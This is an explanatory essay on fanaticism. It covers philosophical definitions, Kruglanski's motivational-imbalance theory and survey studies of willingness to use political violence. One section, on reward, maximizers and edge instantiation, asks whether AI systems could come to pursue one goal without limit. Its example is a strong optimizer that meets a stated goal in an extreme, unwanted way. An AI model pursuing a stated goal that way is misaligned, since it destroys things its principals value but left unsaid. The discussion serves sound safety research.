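# Fanatics, Zealots and Utopian Ideologues: How People Come to Pursue One Value to the Extreme

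## What fanaticism means and why AI researchers ask about it

Fanaticism is devotion to a value that its holder refuses to question or trade off against other values. Fanatics usually share the value with a group and feel that it is under threat. Zealotry means nearly the same thing. A utopian ideologue is someone whose overriding value is a plan for a perfect society. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of the definition of fanaticism, including whether it has to be bad.

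The word took on its present sense in the sixteenth century, when Martin Luther used it against rival reformers and rebellious peasants. One of his targets was Thomas Müntzer, a preacher who put inspiration by the Holy Spirit above scripture and the authorities. Müntzer helped lead the German Peasants' War of 1524–1525, in which around 100,000 peasants died, and his captors tortured and executed him. The philosopher Katsafanas treats him as a model case in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism* because he was wholly committed, certain of his beliefs, and ready to inflict terrible harm on himself and others.

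Most people who value equality, piety or safety never become fanatics. Their values limit one another, so a devout person will miss a service to sit with a sick friend, and someone who cares a great deal about safety will still drive to the coast at the weekend. A few people stop making such trade-offs, and so at times have whole movements and governments, some of which caused millions of deaths. But refusing to trade is common. Psychologists call a value sacred when its holder will not exchange it for ordinary goods such as money or comfort, and Katsafanas points out that sacred values are found throughout religious, political and personal life, far more widely than fanaticism is. Something else must therefore separate fanatics from the many other people who hold something sacred.

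### The Enlightenment account

In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Katsafanas (2019) finds a single account of the fanatic in Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant. On this account, the fanatic has an unwavering commitment to an ideal, refuses to expose it to rational criticism, and believes that the ideal has a non-rational sanction, meaning a warrant from outside shared inquiry, such as a private revelation. The sanction matters because refusing to doubt something can be sensible, as it is with the fact that triangles have three sides.

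Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer and mail carrier whose case appeared in a Boston medical journal in 1880, fits all three conditions. Freeman came to believe that God communicated with him directly, and he killed his sleeping daughter as a test of faith like Abraham's. He assured fellow Adventists that she would rise on the third day. When she did not, he was untroubled. He said that scripture used the word "day" in its own sense and that he did not know how long that was. Katsafanas stresses how local the defect was. Freeman was calm, his reply was even rather clever, and he reasoned well enough apart from the one point he would not examine.

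The account is too broad because it also includes peaceful people. Pope Francis had a lifelong commitment to Catholic doctrine, described the revealed truths of faith as non-negotiable, and based them on revelation. He also condemned violence and preached toleration. (If this reading of Francis is unfair, an imaginary believer with the same three traits would serve as the same example.) Kant followed the account to its logical conclusion and ranked Taoist and Buddhist meditators among the most extreme fanatics, which Katsafanas takes as a sign that something is wrong with the account. Katsafanas calls people who meet the three conditions true believers, and the conditions don't explain why some of them turn against other people.

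Historically, this may be a little unfair to the Enlightenment. The blog post *On Katsafanas on Fanaticism* (2019) objects that "enthusiasts", as English writers called them, had a bad name largely because they rejected authority and seemed to subvert the social order. An account that left this out was bound to make them look harmless. Voltaire, too, reserved the harsher word, "fanatic", for "the man who supports his madness with murder". But including violence in the definition only identifies the dangerous believers, without explaining how they became dangerous.

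### Katsafanas's four features

Katsafanas proposes that fanaticism has four features, which come in degrees and strengthen one another. The fanatic holds a sacred value, needs to treat it as unconditional to keep their identity whole, feels that the value is threatened when other people do not accept it, and identifies with a group that shares it.

His introduction to the subject gives the most exact definition of a sacred value, which has three parts. The value is inviolable, meaning that no amount of an ordinary good justifies sacrificing it. It is incontestable, meaning that even contemplating the exchange is wrong. And it is "dialectically invulnerable", meaning that no argument would dislodge it. The holder may think about objections at length, but the commitment does not depend on the conclusion. Someone can value human life highly without treating it as sacred in this sense. The philosopher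 Peter Singer counts life as immensely valuable but still weighs it against other things, whereas Catholic teaching holds that directly killing an innocent person is always gravely wrong, and on that view the weighing is itself perverse.

The point about identity comes from Nietzsche, who thought that some people would fall apart without something unconditional to hold on to. Katsafanas contrasts them with himself. He can admit that he might have become a doctor or married someone else and remain just as attached to his profession and his wife. A fanatic could not admit the same about his central value without threatening his sense of who he is. If this is right, what a fanatic values matters less than how he values it. Katsafanas cites Devon Arthurs, a neo-Nazi who converted to Islam, replacing one all-demanding creed with another, and confessed in 2017 to killing his two neo-Nazi roommates.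 The case illustrates the pattern Katsafanas has in mind, but a single confession is weak evidence for a general claim about psychology.

Katsafanas illustrates the sense of threat with an opponent of same-sex marriage who grants that it will not reduce the number of traditional marriages, but still feels that traditional marriage becomes less sacred once the law recognizes any other kind. Many values depend on other people in a more practical way. An environmentalist, for example, wants others to care about rivers because one person cannot keep a river clean. The Amish, by contrast, have kept distinctive sacred values for generations without minding much whether their neighbours share them.

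A fanatic's group can be far away, long dead or partly imaginary. Anders Breivik acted alone when he killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, but Tietjen (2023) notes in *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities* that he and other lone attackers claimed in their manifestos to act for a group. Tietjen also observes that fanatics are hostile to outsiders, to lax members of the group, and to their own doubts.

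Together, these features suggest why fanatics would try to suppress dissent. A fanatic's sense of self depends on the group and its value, and the value holds the group together, so disagreement that endangers the value feels like an attack. Argument will not settle the disagreement, because the commitment never rested on argument. Katsafanas claims only that fanatics are disposed to suppress dissent, and he allows that some values work against the disposition. A person who wholeheartedly held freedom from coercion sacred, for example, would struggle to force it on anyone. Katsafanas also built the account from people whom nearly everyone already calls fanatics. It describes a type, but case descriptions cannot show whether these features cause the violence.

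A believer who expects to lose is a hard case for Katsafanas's account. He imagines a Christian who watches the world around him abandon his ideals, feels his own sense of self giving way, and responds with private grief. Katsafanas added group identity to his conditions for fanaticism partly to exclude this person. *On Katsafanas on Fanaticism* argues that the addition does not help, because a group of fatalists could share the cherished value and agree that society is doomed and that nothing they do will matter. They would meet every condition, even though they may never do anything more extreme than play poker together.

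The objection seems to succeed against the four features alone. In *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment*, Katsafanas lists a fifth, a disposition toward violent intolerance, and counts a case as clear fanaticism when the other four produce it. This rightly excludes the resigned believer, but violent intolerance is what needs explaining. The believer's resignation suggests that the missing feature is some belief that action is called for or could change the outcome. Fanatics apparently don't need to think success likely, since Katsafanas remarks that they persist when it looks very doubtful and that calculations of likelihood play little part in their reasoning.

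### Is fanaticism always bad?

The usual test case is the American abolitionist John Brown (1800–1859). In 1856 Brown and his sons posed as lost travellers to get five supporters of slavery to open their doors, then forced them outside, questioned them and killed them with swords. Three years later he attacked the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start a revolt that would free the slaves, and 18 people died. He fought for a just cause and, when asked whether he considered himself an instrument of Providence, answered "I do". In *What's so bad about fanaticism?*, Katsafanas (2024) uses Brown to distinguish the rival positions on fanaticism.

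*Fanaticism* (Cassam, 2021) makes a bad cause part of the definition. Cassam's fanatics have unwarranted contempt for other people's ideals and interests, trample on them in pursuit of "perverted" (morally objectionable) ideals, and see every compromise as a betrayal. He argues that William Lloyd Garrison, a more peaceable abolitionist than Brown, was not a fanatic. Garrison admitted uncertainty, invited argument and rejected force, so Cassam calls him a radical, someone who seeks sweeping change by means outside ordinary politics. Little of that defence applies to Brown, who falls outside Cassam's definition mainly because he was right about slavery. This invites Katsafanas's objection that if two people think and behave alike and only their causes differ, it is odd to call just one of them a fanatic, since we use the same word for stubbornness whether the cause is good or bad.

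Heather Battaly treats fanaticism as neither good nor bad in itself. Katsafanas quotes her conditions, under which fanatics are obsessive in passion, attention and action about one object, at the expense of other things they strongly want. The object can be abolition, a baseball team or racial hatred. In her view, fanaticism can even be a virtue, for instance when it rests on an awareness of oppression and a motive to resist it. Katsafanas replies that a starving person looking for food would meet her conditions, as would many devoted parents.

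Two other defenders start from politics. Olson (2007), in *The Freshness of Fanaticism*, draws on the speeches of the abolitionist Wendell Phillips and defines zealotry as a strategy of dividing the public into friends and enemies of a position and pressuring the moderates in between. Toscano (2010), in *Fanaticism*, focuses on who uses the word and why, and argues that the charge serves to demonize opponents and treat their politics as a matter of psychology. Supporters of slavery used it that way. Neither argument shows that the state of mind Katsafanas describes is harmless, since a person can follow Olson's strategy and still have a secure sense of self.

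Katsafanas thinks that Brown was a fanatic, that fanaticism is a vice, and that a vice can do good. He uses "devotion" for what is admirable in such people, a commitment that argument will not dislodge but that can coexist with disagreement. Fanaticism is devotion plus an exaggerated sense of threat. The distinction is useful, but it fits Brown poorly. As evidence of Brown's fanaticism, Katsafanas cites Brown's certainty, his sense of divine mission and the opinion of contemporaries who thought him mad. None of this shows that Brown treated mere disagreement as an attack, and the evil he fought was real. By Katsafanas's own standard, Brown might have been devoted rather than fanatical, even though he killed people. Katsafanas says that his argument does not depend on the example.

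Philosophers still disagree about how to define fanaticism. In *Affective polarization, wholeheartedness, and fanaticism*, Tanesini (2025) argues against Katsafanas that fanaticism need not be a rational failing or a moral pathology. Tanesini accepts that it often is one, because hostility between political camps tends to produce fanaticism through emotions that do not fit the facts. For studying how people become fanatics, a definition that leaves open whether their cause is good works better. Otherwise, one would have to settle who was right before asking how anyone became so single-minded.

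### Conviction, and a different use of the word

Strong moral conviction differs from fanaticism. Nelson Mandela gave himself wholeheartedly to a cause and endured extreme hardship for it, and Katsafanas cites him as a reason not to treat every commitment that involves great sacrifice and no doubt as fanatical. Cassam distinguishes the two by willingness to compromise. A person of principle will make many concessions, especially for the sake of peace, and refuses only what the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls rotten compromises, which set up or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, whereas a fanatic considers every compromise rotten. Responses to dissent are a second sign, since someone with a secure conviction can find dissent mistaken, even maddening, without feeling personally endangered by it.

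Decision theorists use "fanaticism" in a technical sense that has little to do with zealotry. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one option saves 1,000 lives for certain, and another has a one in a billion chance of saving ten trillion. The gamble has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so someone who maximizes expected value would choose it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. A theory is fanatical in this sense if it ranks even a tiny chance of a prize above any sure good, as long as the prize is large enough. Someone could accept such a theory calmly, without having enemies or belonging to a group. Accepting it is almost the opposite of holding a value sacred, because the theory allows any good to be traded for enough of another.

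### Reward, maximizers and edge instantiation

AI researchers ask about fanaticism because they also work with agents whose goals result from learning, and some fear that such an agent could end up pursuing one thing without limit.

Much of today's AI training uses reward. The system produces an answer or carries out a task, and a person, a program or another AI model scores the result. This score is the reward. Over many repetitions, an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward thus shapes the system from outside, somewhat as praise shapes a child. The system need not end up with reward as its goal, just as a child raised with praise need not value praise above everything else. It could have several goals, or none that lasts from one task to the next.

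A maximizer is an agent that ranks all outcomes by a single measure and always takes the action with the highest expected score on it. If the measure is only the number of stamps in a collection, the agent always prefers to have one more stamp, no matter what else is lost.

Adding more values to the measure does not automatically fix this. Suppose a maximizer has 100 units of effort, and each unit buys either 1 of one good or 0.9 of another. If the measure is the plain sum of the two goods, all 100 units go to the first, because each unit does slightly better there. If additional amounts of each good count for less and less, for instance because the measure adds the square roots of the two quantities, the best division is about 53 units to 47. So how learned values combine matters, as well as how many there are.

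Edge instantiation is the tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a stated goal in an extreme form that the person who set it did not want. For example, a restaurant owner might ask a program to minimize the average delivery time. A weak program compares a few dozen rotas and cuts the average from 40 minutes to 34. A much stronger one searches every possible policy and gets the average down to three minutes by accepting orders only from the building next door. The owner also wanted plenty of customers but didn't think to say so. A stronger search is more likely to find such extreme solutions, which can eliminate things the owner values but left out of the instruction.

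Human fanatics differ from maximizers in several ways. Sacred values often work as prohibitions. A Catholic who holds life sacred will refuse to kill one innocent person to save five, while a maximizer of lives saved would do it. Fanatics also pay little attention to the odds, which a maximizer tracks constantly, and a maximizer doesn't need a fragile identity, a group or an enemy. But in both, one consideration overrides all the others, which is enough to raise the question of whether human fanatics are evidence that learned values can turn into single-minded maximization, and under what conditions.

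People are the best-documented general-purpose agents that learn much of what they value, and some of them have sacrificed nearly everything to a single end. Far more people never do, and they are evidence too, though it is disputed how much can be learned about AI from either group. Much depends on what causes fanaticism. If it depends on a threatened identity and a group to defend, the human record gives little reason to expect it in a system that has neither. But if it is enough for one goal to crowd out the rest, which psychologists can briefly bring about in a laboratory, the worry applies to many more systems.

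## Laboratory experiments on a single dominant goal

Psychologists can use a short writing exercise or a word flashed on a screen to make one goal crowd out others for a few minutes. The main theory behind such experiments comes from Arie Kruglanski, a social psychologist at the University of Maryland, and his collaborators. *On the psychology of extremism* (Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues, 2021) traces extreme behaviour of every kind to motivational imbalance, a state in which one need dominates and the others no longer limit what a person will do.

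### How one need takes over

People need food, rest, safety, company, some control over their lives and the respect of others, and several of these needs are normally active at once. Theorists list the needs differently, but on every list they limit one another. For example, a soldier who wants admiration could win it by an act of heroism, but he also wants to live.

One need can come to dominate in two ways. It may become much stronger because a person has gone without something or has an unusual chance to gain it. Or the other needs may fade, as when someone with no friends nearby throws himself into his work. Either way, attention goes to the dominant need and the mind suppresses competing goals, a process psychologists call goal shielding. The person may then do things that those goals had prevented. Many of these acts are counterfinal means, which serve one goal while damaging others.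 A starving person may steal, or eat things that would normally disgust him. Kruglanski (2018) points out in *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* that even fruit flies more readily eat bitter and possibly toxic food as they get hungrier.

Kruglanski thinks that violent extremism is driven by the need for personal significance, the desire to matter and to be respected by oneself and by people one admires. Humiliation, failure and discrimination can arouse this need by making people feel less significant, and the prospect of becoming a hero can arouse it too. For example, a humiliated person who takes revenge feels that he counts again.

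Most people who want to matter find peaceful ways to do it, so the theory has to explain why a few choose violence. Part of the explanation is a narrative about what earns respect, such as that whoever fights the group's enemies is a hero. The rest is a network of people who believe the narrative. According to Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues in *To the Fringe and Back* (2017), the members' agreement makes the narrative seem true, and their approval rewards anyone who acts on it. Ability also limits how people can pursue a goal. Someone who is passionate about a dangerous sport but physically unfit for it may end up as an extreme fan, collecting clippings about its champions.

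### How a small shift in priorities can change conduct

Simple arithmetic shows how a gradual change in priorities could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an activist can serve his main goal in two ways. Option A, a petition, advances the goal by 6 points and doesn't affect his other goals. Option B, a petrol bomb, advances it by 8 points but sets his other goals back by 10, since he could go to prison. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight he puts on the main goal, and 1 − *w* the weight he puts on everything else. Option A then scores 6*w*, and option B scores 8*w* − 10(1 − *w*), or 18*w* − 10. B scores higher when *w* is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

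If he weighs the two sides equally, A wins by 3 to −1. At a weight of 0.8, A still wins, by 4.8 to 4.4. At 0.85, B wins by 5.3 to 5.1, so a small change in his priorities has moved him from petitions to petrol bombs.

The jump is so large only because he has no option between the two extremes. If he could also choose an illegal blockade that gives the main goal 7 and takes 3 from the others, he would switch to the blockade at a weight of 0.75 and to the petrol bomb only at 0.875. With enough options in between, his behavior would change about as gradually as his priorities.

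Taking away the harmless option has the opposite effect. If nobody will accept his petition and the only alternative to the petrol bomb is to do nothing, which scores 0, he chooses the bomb once *w* passes 5/9, or about 0.56. A man with a weight of 0.6 would therefore throw a bomb only if he couldn't petition. This fits Bélanger's observation in *The sociocognitive processes of ideological obsession* (2021) that people tend to turn to ideological violence as a last resort, when ordinary routes to respect seem closed. The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured such weights in an extremist.

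### Goal shielding in students

The basic evidence for goal shielding comes from six studies in *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002). When people had in mind a goal they were committed to, other goals came to mind less readily. The strength of the effect varied with commitment, anxiety, depression, tenacity and the desire for quick, definite answers. People suppressed a rival goal more if it served the same broader purpose as the main one, and less if it helped with the main one. Shielding also helped them reach their goals. It is therefore a normal and useful part of getting things done, as when a student forgets her friends during exam week.

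Researchers usually detect suppression by timing how fast people recognize words. In one of three experiments in Köpetz's *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (2007), 104 students first thought about the goal of being healthy. Later, a computer flashed a word too briefly for them to read, and they decided whether the letters that followed formed a word. Students whose rival goal was drinking alcohol took 572 milliseconds to recognize words about alcohol after a flash of a health word, and 552 after a neutral one. The 20-millisecond difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Köpetz found no such slowing when the rival goal was getting in shape or doing well in school, which people can pursue while staying healthy.

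Köpetz also examined how other goals restrict what people are willing to do. At lunchtime, 38 male students listed either three things they still had to do that day or three things they had already done. They then picked the foods they wanted from a list, half of which were easy to get at the nearby food court. Students who listed remaining tasks chose an average of 3.6 easy foods and 1.6 hard ones, while the others chose 4.4 and 4.2. Thinking about what they still had to do had narrowed their choice to meals that left time to do it.

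*The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports five later experiments on the same narrowing and what removes it. Kruglanski describes one in which students who cared equally about enjoying food and controlling their weight considered what to have for lunch. The experimenters strengthened some students' goal of enjoying food by having them contrast its value with the obstacles to it. These students listed more foods than the rest, and the additional foods had more calories. Another experiment linked the longer lists to suppression of the dieting goal.

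The lunch studies show the whole sequence that the theory describes, in which one goal grows stronger, its rival fades, and people consider options that the rival had ruled out. The only such option in these studies was a fattening lunch, so they show that the mechanism exists in a mild form, but not whether it can overcome a fear of death or a horror of killing.

### Why costly acts can look effective

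Klein (2011), in *The Augmentation Effect*, proposed that the harm an act does makes it look effective, because people assume that something so harmful in other ways must serve its main goal well. This would explain why someone might prefer a harmful act to a harmless one that also works, whereas suppressing other goals would explain only why he ignores the harm.

During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, Klein gave 262 students a made-up report that described three medicines as "sufficiently effective". One was cheap and easy to get, another was expensive and hard to get, and the report didn't give the price or availability of the third. The students rated the expensive medicine as the most effective, and the effect was large (a partial eta squared of 0.36, on a scale of explained variation from 0 to 1). Some students had read that the medicines treated swine flu and others that they treated the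 common cold. Klein expected the swine flu group to be more committed to getting well. That group chose the expensive medicine slightly more often than the cold group did, but both groups chose the cheap one more often than the expensive one.

Shoppers often take a high price as a sign of quality, and 14 of the 90 students who chose the expensive medicine wrote that its ingredients must be better. Swine flu also frightened people more than a cold, so it may have been sensible to pay more to treat it. In a second study, Klein asked 65 students to name a goal of their own, a method of pursuing it, and another goal that the method would harm. Reminding them of the harmed goal made the method look more extreme to them, but not more effective. This fits the theory in a different way, since active rival goals are supposed to hold people back.

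Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfinality*, had more success. They showed 49 students a label describing a mouthwash that killed germs either with or without a burning sensation. The more burning the students expected, the better they thought the mouthwash would prevent sore throats. In a similar experiment online, 200 people also thought the burning version was more effective, but the effect was weak, equivalent to a correlation of 0.14.

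Two further studies by Schumpe and colleagues complicate the theory. Among 144 people who judged a fitness programme, pain made the programme seem more effective only to those who cared a lot about both fitness and comfort. Among 203 people with tattoos, harm to another goal, such as getting a job, was unrelated overall to how well they thought the tattoo had served its purpose. It was linked to higher ratings only among people to whom both goals mattered. Yet someone in a state of motivational imbalance should have stopped caring about the rival goal, and so should no longer see an act that harms it as especially effective.

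As a possible solution, Klein had suggested that people learn to associate cost with effectiveness while they still care about the cost, and that the association survives after they stop caring. A recruit who once feared death might still see a suicide attack as powerful after the fear had gone. This is possible, but the experiments did not follow anyone through such a change. If it does happen, it lowers the threshold for extreme conduct. In the arithmetic above, if the cost raises the petrol bomb's perceived value to the main goal from 8 to 9, the required weight falls from 0.83 to 0.77.

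### Losing significance and following a group

In *Ideological Passion and Radical Activism*, Bélanger, Adam-Troian and colleagues (2021) tested the theory on supporters of political causes. They induced a loss of personal significance in 612 Black Lives Matter supporters and a gain in 416 environmentalists. The loss strengthened the link between support for radical action and obsessive passion, a rigid attachment to a cause on which a person's self-worth depends. The gain weakened that link. It also reduced goal shielding, and this reduction was associated with less support for radical action, as the theory predicts.

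Bélanger and colleagues expected the group's losses and gains to work in the same way, but found no such effect. This is surprising, since extremist narratives tend to dwell on the humiliation of a whole people. Such stories may move people mainly when they feel personally humiliated.

The size of these effects is hard to judge. Before the two experiments, the same researchers surveyed 238 Republicans and estimated that the link between obsessive passion and support for radical acts was about three times as strong among people who often felt humiliated as among those who seldom did. But hardly anyone reported much humiliation. The average was 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the "low" level used in the comparison works out to about 0.8, which is below the scale's minimum. So the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the ratio. Bélanger and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including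 Webber and colleagues (2018), that connect a loss of significance with support for political violence.

Experiments have given less support to the roles of narrative and network. In *The Socio-Ideological Means Model of Radicalization* (2025), a dissertation supervised by Kruglanski, Ellenberg tried to separate the two. In four experiments, Americans read an argument from their own values for either voting in the 2024 election or boycotting it, along with a statement that a community sharing their cause favoured the opposite. Ellenberg expected ambitious people, and those who trust their own judgement, to follow the argument, and expected a large or prestigious community to pull people the other way. None of these predictions held. Ellenberg then ran three more experiments and a correlational study on other subjects, such as military spending and an imaginary campus technology, and the predictions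 failed there too. The eight studies had 1,540 participants in all.

In the data, Ellenberg later noticed that more ambitious participants tended to say both that they would vote and that they would boycott the election. Ellenberg thinks a strong need for significance makes people open to more ways of meeting it, even contradictory ones. But the same pattern would appear if some people gave high answers to every question. Ellenberg now argues that narrative and network cannot be separated, because groups form around stories that need a group to vouch for them. This is plausible, but the idea came from the same data used to support it, so it needs a new test. Voting and boycotting are also ordinary acts, so a failure to influence them is weak evidence about violence.

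Ambition may matter more when something blocks it. *Ambition and extreme behavior* (2023) links ambition to self-sacrifice through relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one deserves compared with others.

### Does a dominant need explain anything?

If all we know is that a man blew himself up for a cause, we learn nothing by adding that his need for significance was dominant. In the example above, anyone who picks the petrol bomb over the petition must have a weight over 5/6, so an observer can always find a weight that fits the choice. The breadth of "significance" makes this problem worse. Kruglanski includes vengeance, devotion to a leader, the rewards of paradise and even payments to a bomber's family, so it is hard to think of a motive that the term excludes.

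The theory explains behavior when researchers first change or measure the need and then use it to predict what people will do. Köpetz and colleagues did this with lunch, and Bélanger and colleagues did it with support for radical action. Unlike a mere label, the theory also predicts that reviving a neglected goal should restrain people even if their main goal is as strong as ever. Klein's reminders offer a little evidence for this.

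Wood and Hales (2024) ran a broader test in *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, combining 248 correlations from samples totalling 30,082 people. Overall, needs had almost no relationship with extremism (*r* = 0.02), but this average combines two opposite results. People whose needs were better satisfied were slightly less extreme (*r* = −0.09), while people with a stronger desire to have a need met were more extreme (*r* = 0.21). For respect and significance, the need that Kruglanski considers central, the correlation was 0.08 and not statistically significant.

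That last figure is disappointing for the theory but does not refute it. It combines studies of how much respect people had with studies of how much they wanted, and these tend to cancel out. The theory also concerns how strong one need is relative to a person's other needs, which a correlation with a single need does not measure. The differences between ideologies are harder to reconcile with the theory. Needs were associated with more Islamist extremism (*r* = 0.19) but less far-left extremism (*r* = −0.21), although the theory attributes both to the same mechanism. Only two of the 248 correlations involved actual behaviour, while the rest involved attitudes, intentions and support.

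Goal shielding has been replicated most consistently, across several sets of experiments. The idea that costly acts look more effective has been only partly supported, and Ellenberg's predictions about narrative and network failed every time. Kruglanski supervised the Köpetz, Klein and Ellenberg theses and co-authored most of the other studies described here, so replications by laboratories with no connection to him would be especially valuable.

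The short duration of experiments is a greater difficulty. An experimenter can strengthen a goal for a few minutes, whereas members of militant far-right organizations stay for about ten years on average, according to a study that Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues cite. Kruglanski accepts that an imbalance normally passes once the need is met, as hunger does after a meal. He thinks narrative and network sustain it for years in human beings. Those parts of the theory have the weakest experimental support, so experiments are much better evidence of how an imbalance might begin than of how it lasts. Personality may also help explain why it lasts. Szumowska, Kruglanski and Kopetz (2023), in *Extremism and the Extreme Personality*, argue that some people are more prone to imbalance than others. If so, people who remain extremists may differ from others in personality as well as circumstances.

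The theory also covers extremes that people admire. Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues include Mother Teresa and Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and humanitarian, because very few people would deny themselves so much for others. They also classify wingsuit flying as extreme because flyers risk their lives. None of these people needed an enemy or felt threatened by those who lived differently, so imbalance is a much wider category than the fanaticism that Katsafanas describes. A dominant need therefore cannot explain cruelty by itself. Suicide bombers, like wingsuit flyers, set aside their own safety, but they must also set aside any objection to killing.

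Bélanger argues that ideological obsession weakens that objection too, partly by making opponents seem less than human. He and his colleagues showed environmentalists images of oil-industry supporters' faces gradually turning into objects such as statues and dolls, and asked them to press a key when a face no longer looked human. Participants who were more obsessive about their cause pressed the key sooner, and those who pressed sooner also expressed more support for violence against their opponents. The researchers measured obsession with a questionnaire rather than inducing it, so the result cannot show whether the obsession came first. The more obsessive participants might also press early for any face. Ruling that out would require showing that they pressed later for the faces of people they had nothing against.

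## Surveys and field experiments on willingness to use violence

Psychologists cannot ethically turn volunteers into fanatics, so they study people who have cared about a cause for years, mostly by asking how they feel about it and what they would do for it. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) combined 127 such studies from 20 countries. Most of the studies had questioned people only once. The review distinguished between radical attitudes (approval of violence for a cause), radical intentions (willingness to use violence for it) and radical behaviour.

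Background facts such as income and education generally had the weakest links with all three. Poverty, for example, is a poor predictor. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite a comparison in which 90% of Palestinian terrorists had full-time jobs, against 60% of the general population. Psychological traits had stronger links, as did factors already known from research on ordinary crime. Thirty-seven factors had a statistically significant correlation with radical intentions, and 12 of these correlations were moderate or large.

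| Factor | Meaning | Correlation (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity fusion | Feeling at one with a group or cause | 0.52 |
| Obsessive passion | Rigid attachment on which self-worth depends | 0.50 |
| Radical attitudes | Approval of violence for a cause | 0.48 |
| Negative affect | Fear, distress and similar feelings | 0.47 |
| Activism intent | Willingness to take part in peaceful activism | 0.44 |
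| Commitment | Importance of the cause to the person | 0.43 |
| Anger | Readiness to become angry | 0.40 |
| In-group superiority | Belief that one's own group is better | 0.37 |
| Perceived discrimination | Sense of unfair treatment as a group member | 0.37 |
| Moral neutralization | Justifying violence that one's own standards would otherwise forbid | 0.36 |
| Collective relative deprivation | Belief that one's group gets less than it deserves | 0.36 |
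| Past activism | Having taken part before | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.52 is large for psychology. Someone one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) above the mean in identity fusion tends to be about half a standard deviation above the mean in willingness to use violence. Identity fusion shares 27% of its variation with willingness, and past activism shares 11%, figures obtained by squaring the correlations. Among people with the same fusion score, willingness would still vary about 85% as widely as it does in the whole population.

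### Twelve factors in competition

These factors overlap. Someone who feels at one with a movement probably also thinks about it constantly and resents insults to it, so each correlation partly reflects the others. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* by measuring all 12 in the same 10,407 people, who answered an online survey in 40 countries. They recruited supporters of the main governing party in most countries, Muslims in most Muslim-majority countries, and Hindus in India. Canadians, for instance, rated their willingness to "physically attack people who ridicule or oppose the Liberal Party of Canada". Violent intentions averaged 2.13 across all countries, on a scale from 1 to 7.

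Among other methods, the researchers used a random forest, which grows many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. They measured each factor's importance by shuffling its values among respondents and checking how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling moral neutralization worsened the predictions most, followed by obsessive passion and perceived discrimination. The forest's average squared error was 1.37, against a total variance of about 3.0, so the variables together accounted for a little over half of the variance in stated intentions. The researchers included radical attitudes in only some of the runs, where they ranked high, as one would expect of a measure so close to the outcome.

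Bélanger and colleagues also used regression, which estimates how intentions vary with one factor among people who are alike on the others. The same three factors had the largest coefficients. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Factor | Within countries | Average across 41 samples | Imprisoned jihadists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral neutralization | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.56) | 0.98 (0.68 to 1.28) |
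| Obsessive passion | 0.29 (0.25 to 0.34) | 0.51 (0.43 to 0.60) | 0.68 (0.49 to 0.88) |
| Perceived discrimination | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.38) | 0.16 (−0.01 to 0.32) |

The within-country coefficients seem to be in questionnaire points, so a person who scores one point higher on moral neutralization than an otherwise similar compatriot would score 0.42 points higher on violent intentions. Obsessive passion looks weaker in that column mainly because its scores are more spread out. Multiplying each coefficient by its factor's standard deviation gives 0.51, 0.50 and 0.31, which nearly match the averages in the next column. So moral neutralization and obsessive passion matter about equally, and discrimination matters less.

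Knowing whether someone's cause was left-wing, right-wing or religious added little once the model included these three factors. This gives some support to Katsafanas's emphasis on how people hold their values. Intentions hardly changed across the lower scores for moral neutralization but climbed steeply above the average, whereas they rose steadily with perceived discrimination.

Identity fusion had the highest correlation in the earlier studies but was a weak predictor when tested against the others here. It may still matter. If fusion with a cause makes people obsessive, and obsession makes them willing to fight, then comparing equally obsessive people will hide most of fusion's effect. Similarly, a study comparing smokers and nonsmokers with equally damaged lungs would miss most of the harm from smoking. Bélanger and colleagues accept this possibility and add that fusion may matter more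 in small, already radical groups than among ordinary party supporters.

Moral neutralization has the opposite problem of perhaps being too close to what it is supposed to predict. Anyone willing to attack opponents will probably agree that attacking people can be justified, and might have found the justification after becoming willing. The questions about neutralization did not mention the cause (one asked whether it is all right to fight to protect your friends), which reduces the overlap but does not remove it.

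Careless answers could also have distorted the results. Average scores for moral neutralization, perceived discrimination and violent intentions were all close to 2, so a few hundred people who ticked high numbers without reading could make these scales correlate. Careless answering would favour factors with low averages, and the three strongest factors had the lowest averages relative to the length of their scales, apart from radical attitudes. But genuine extremism is also rare and would produce the same pattern. The survey included an attention check, but only near the beginning.

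### Obsessive and harmonious passion

Psychologists distinguish between harmonious and obsessive passion for a cause. Someone with harmonious passion makes the cause central to her life but stays in control of her involvement, so she can miss a meeting to attend her sister's wedding and feel no worse about herself. Someone with obsessive passion feels compelled to go to the meeting because his self-worth depends on the cause. Both may spend the same number of hours on it in an ordinary week. In the 40-country survey, harmonious passion was not consistently correlated with violent intentions, so caring intensely about politics or religion is apparently not enough to make people violent.

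Earlier studies suggest that obsession works partly through goal shielding and partly through sensitivity to threat. *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (Bélanger, Snook and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which obsessive Muslims who read criticism of Islam reported more hatred. In another study, messages meant to discourage violence increased support for it among obsessive people, but less so if they had first affirmed their self-worth. Both findings fit Katsafanas's claim that fanatics feel threatened by disagreement.

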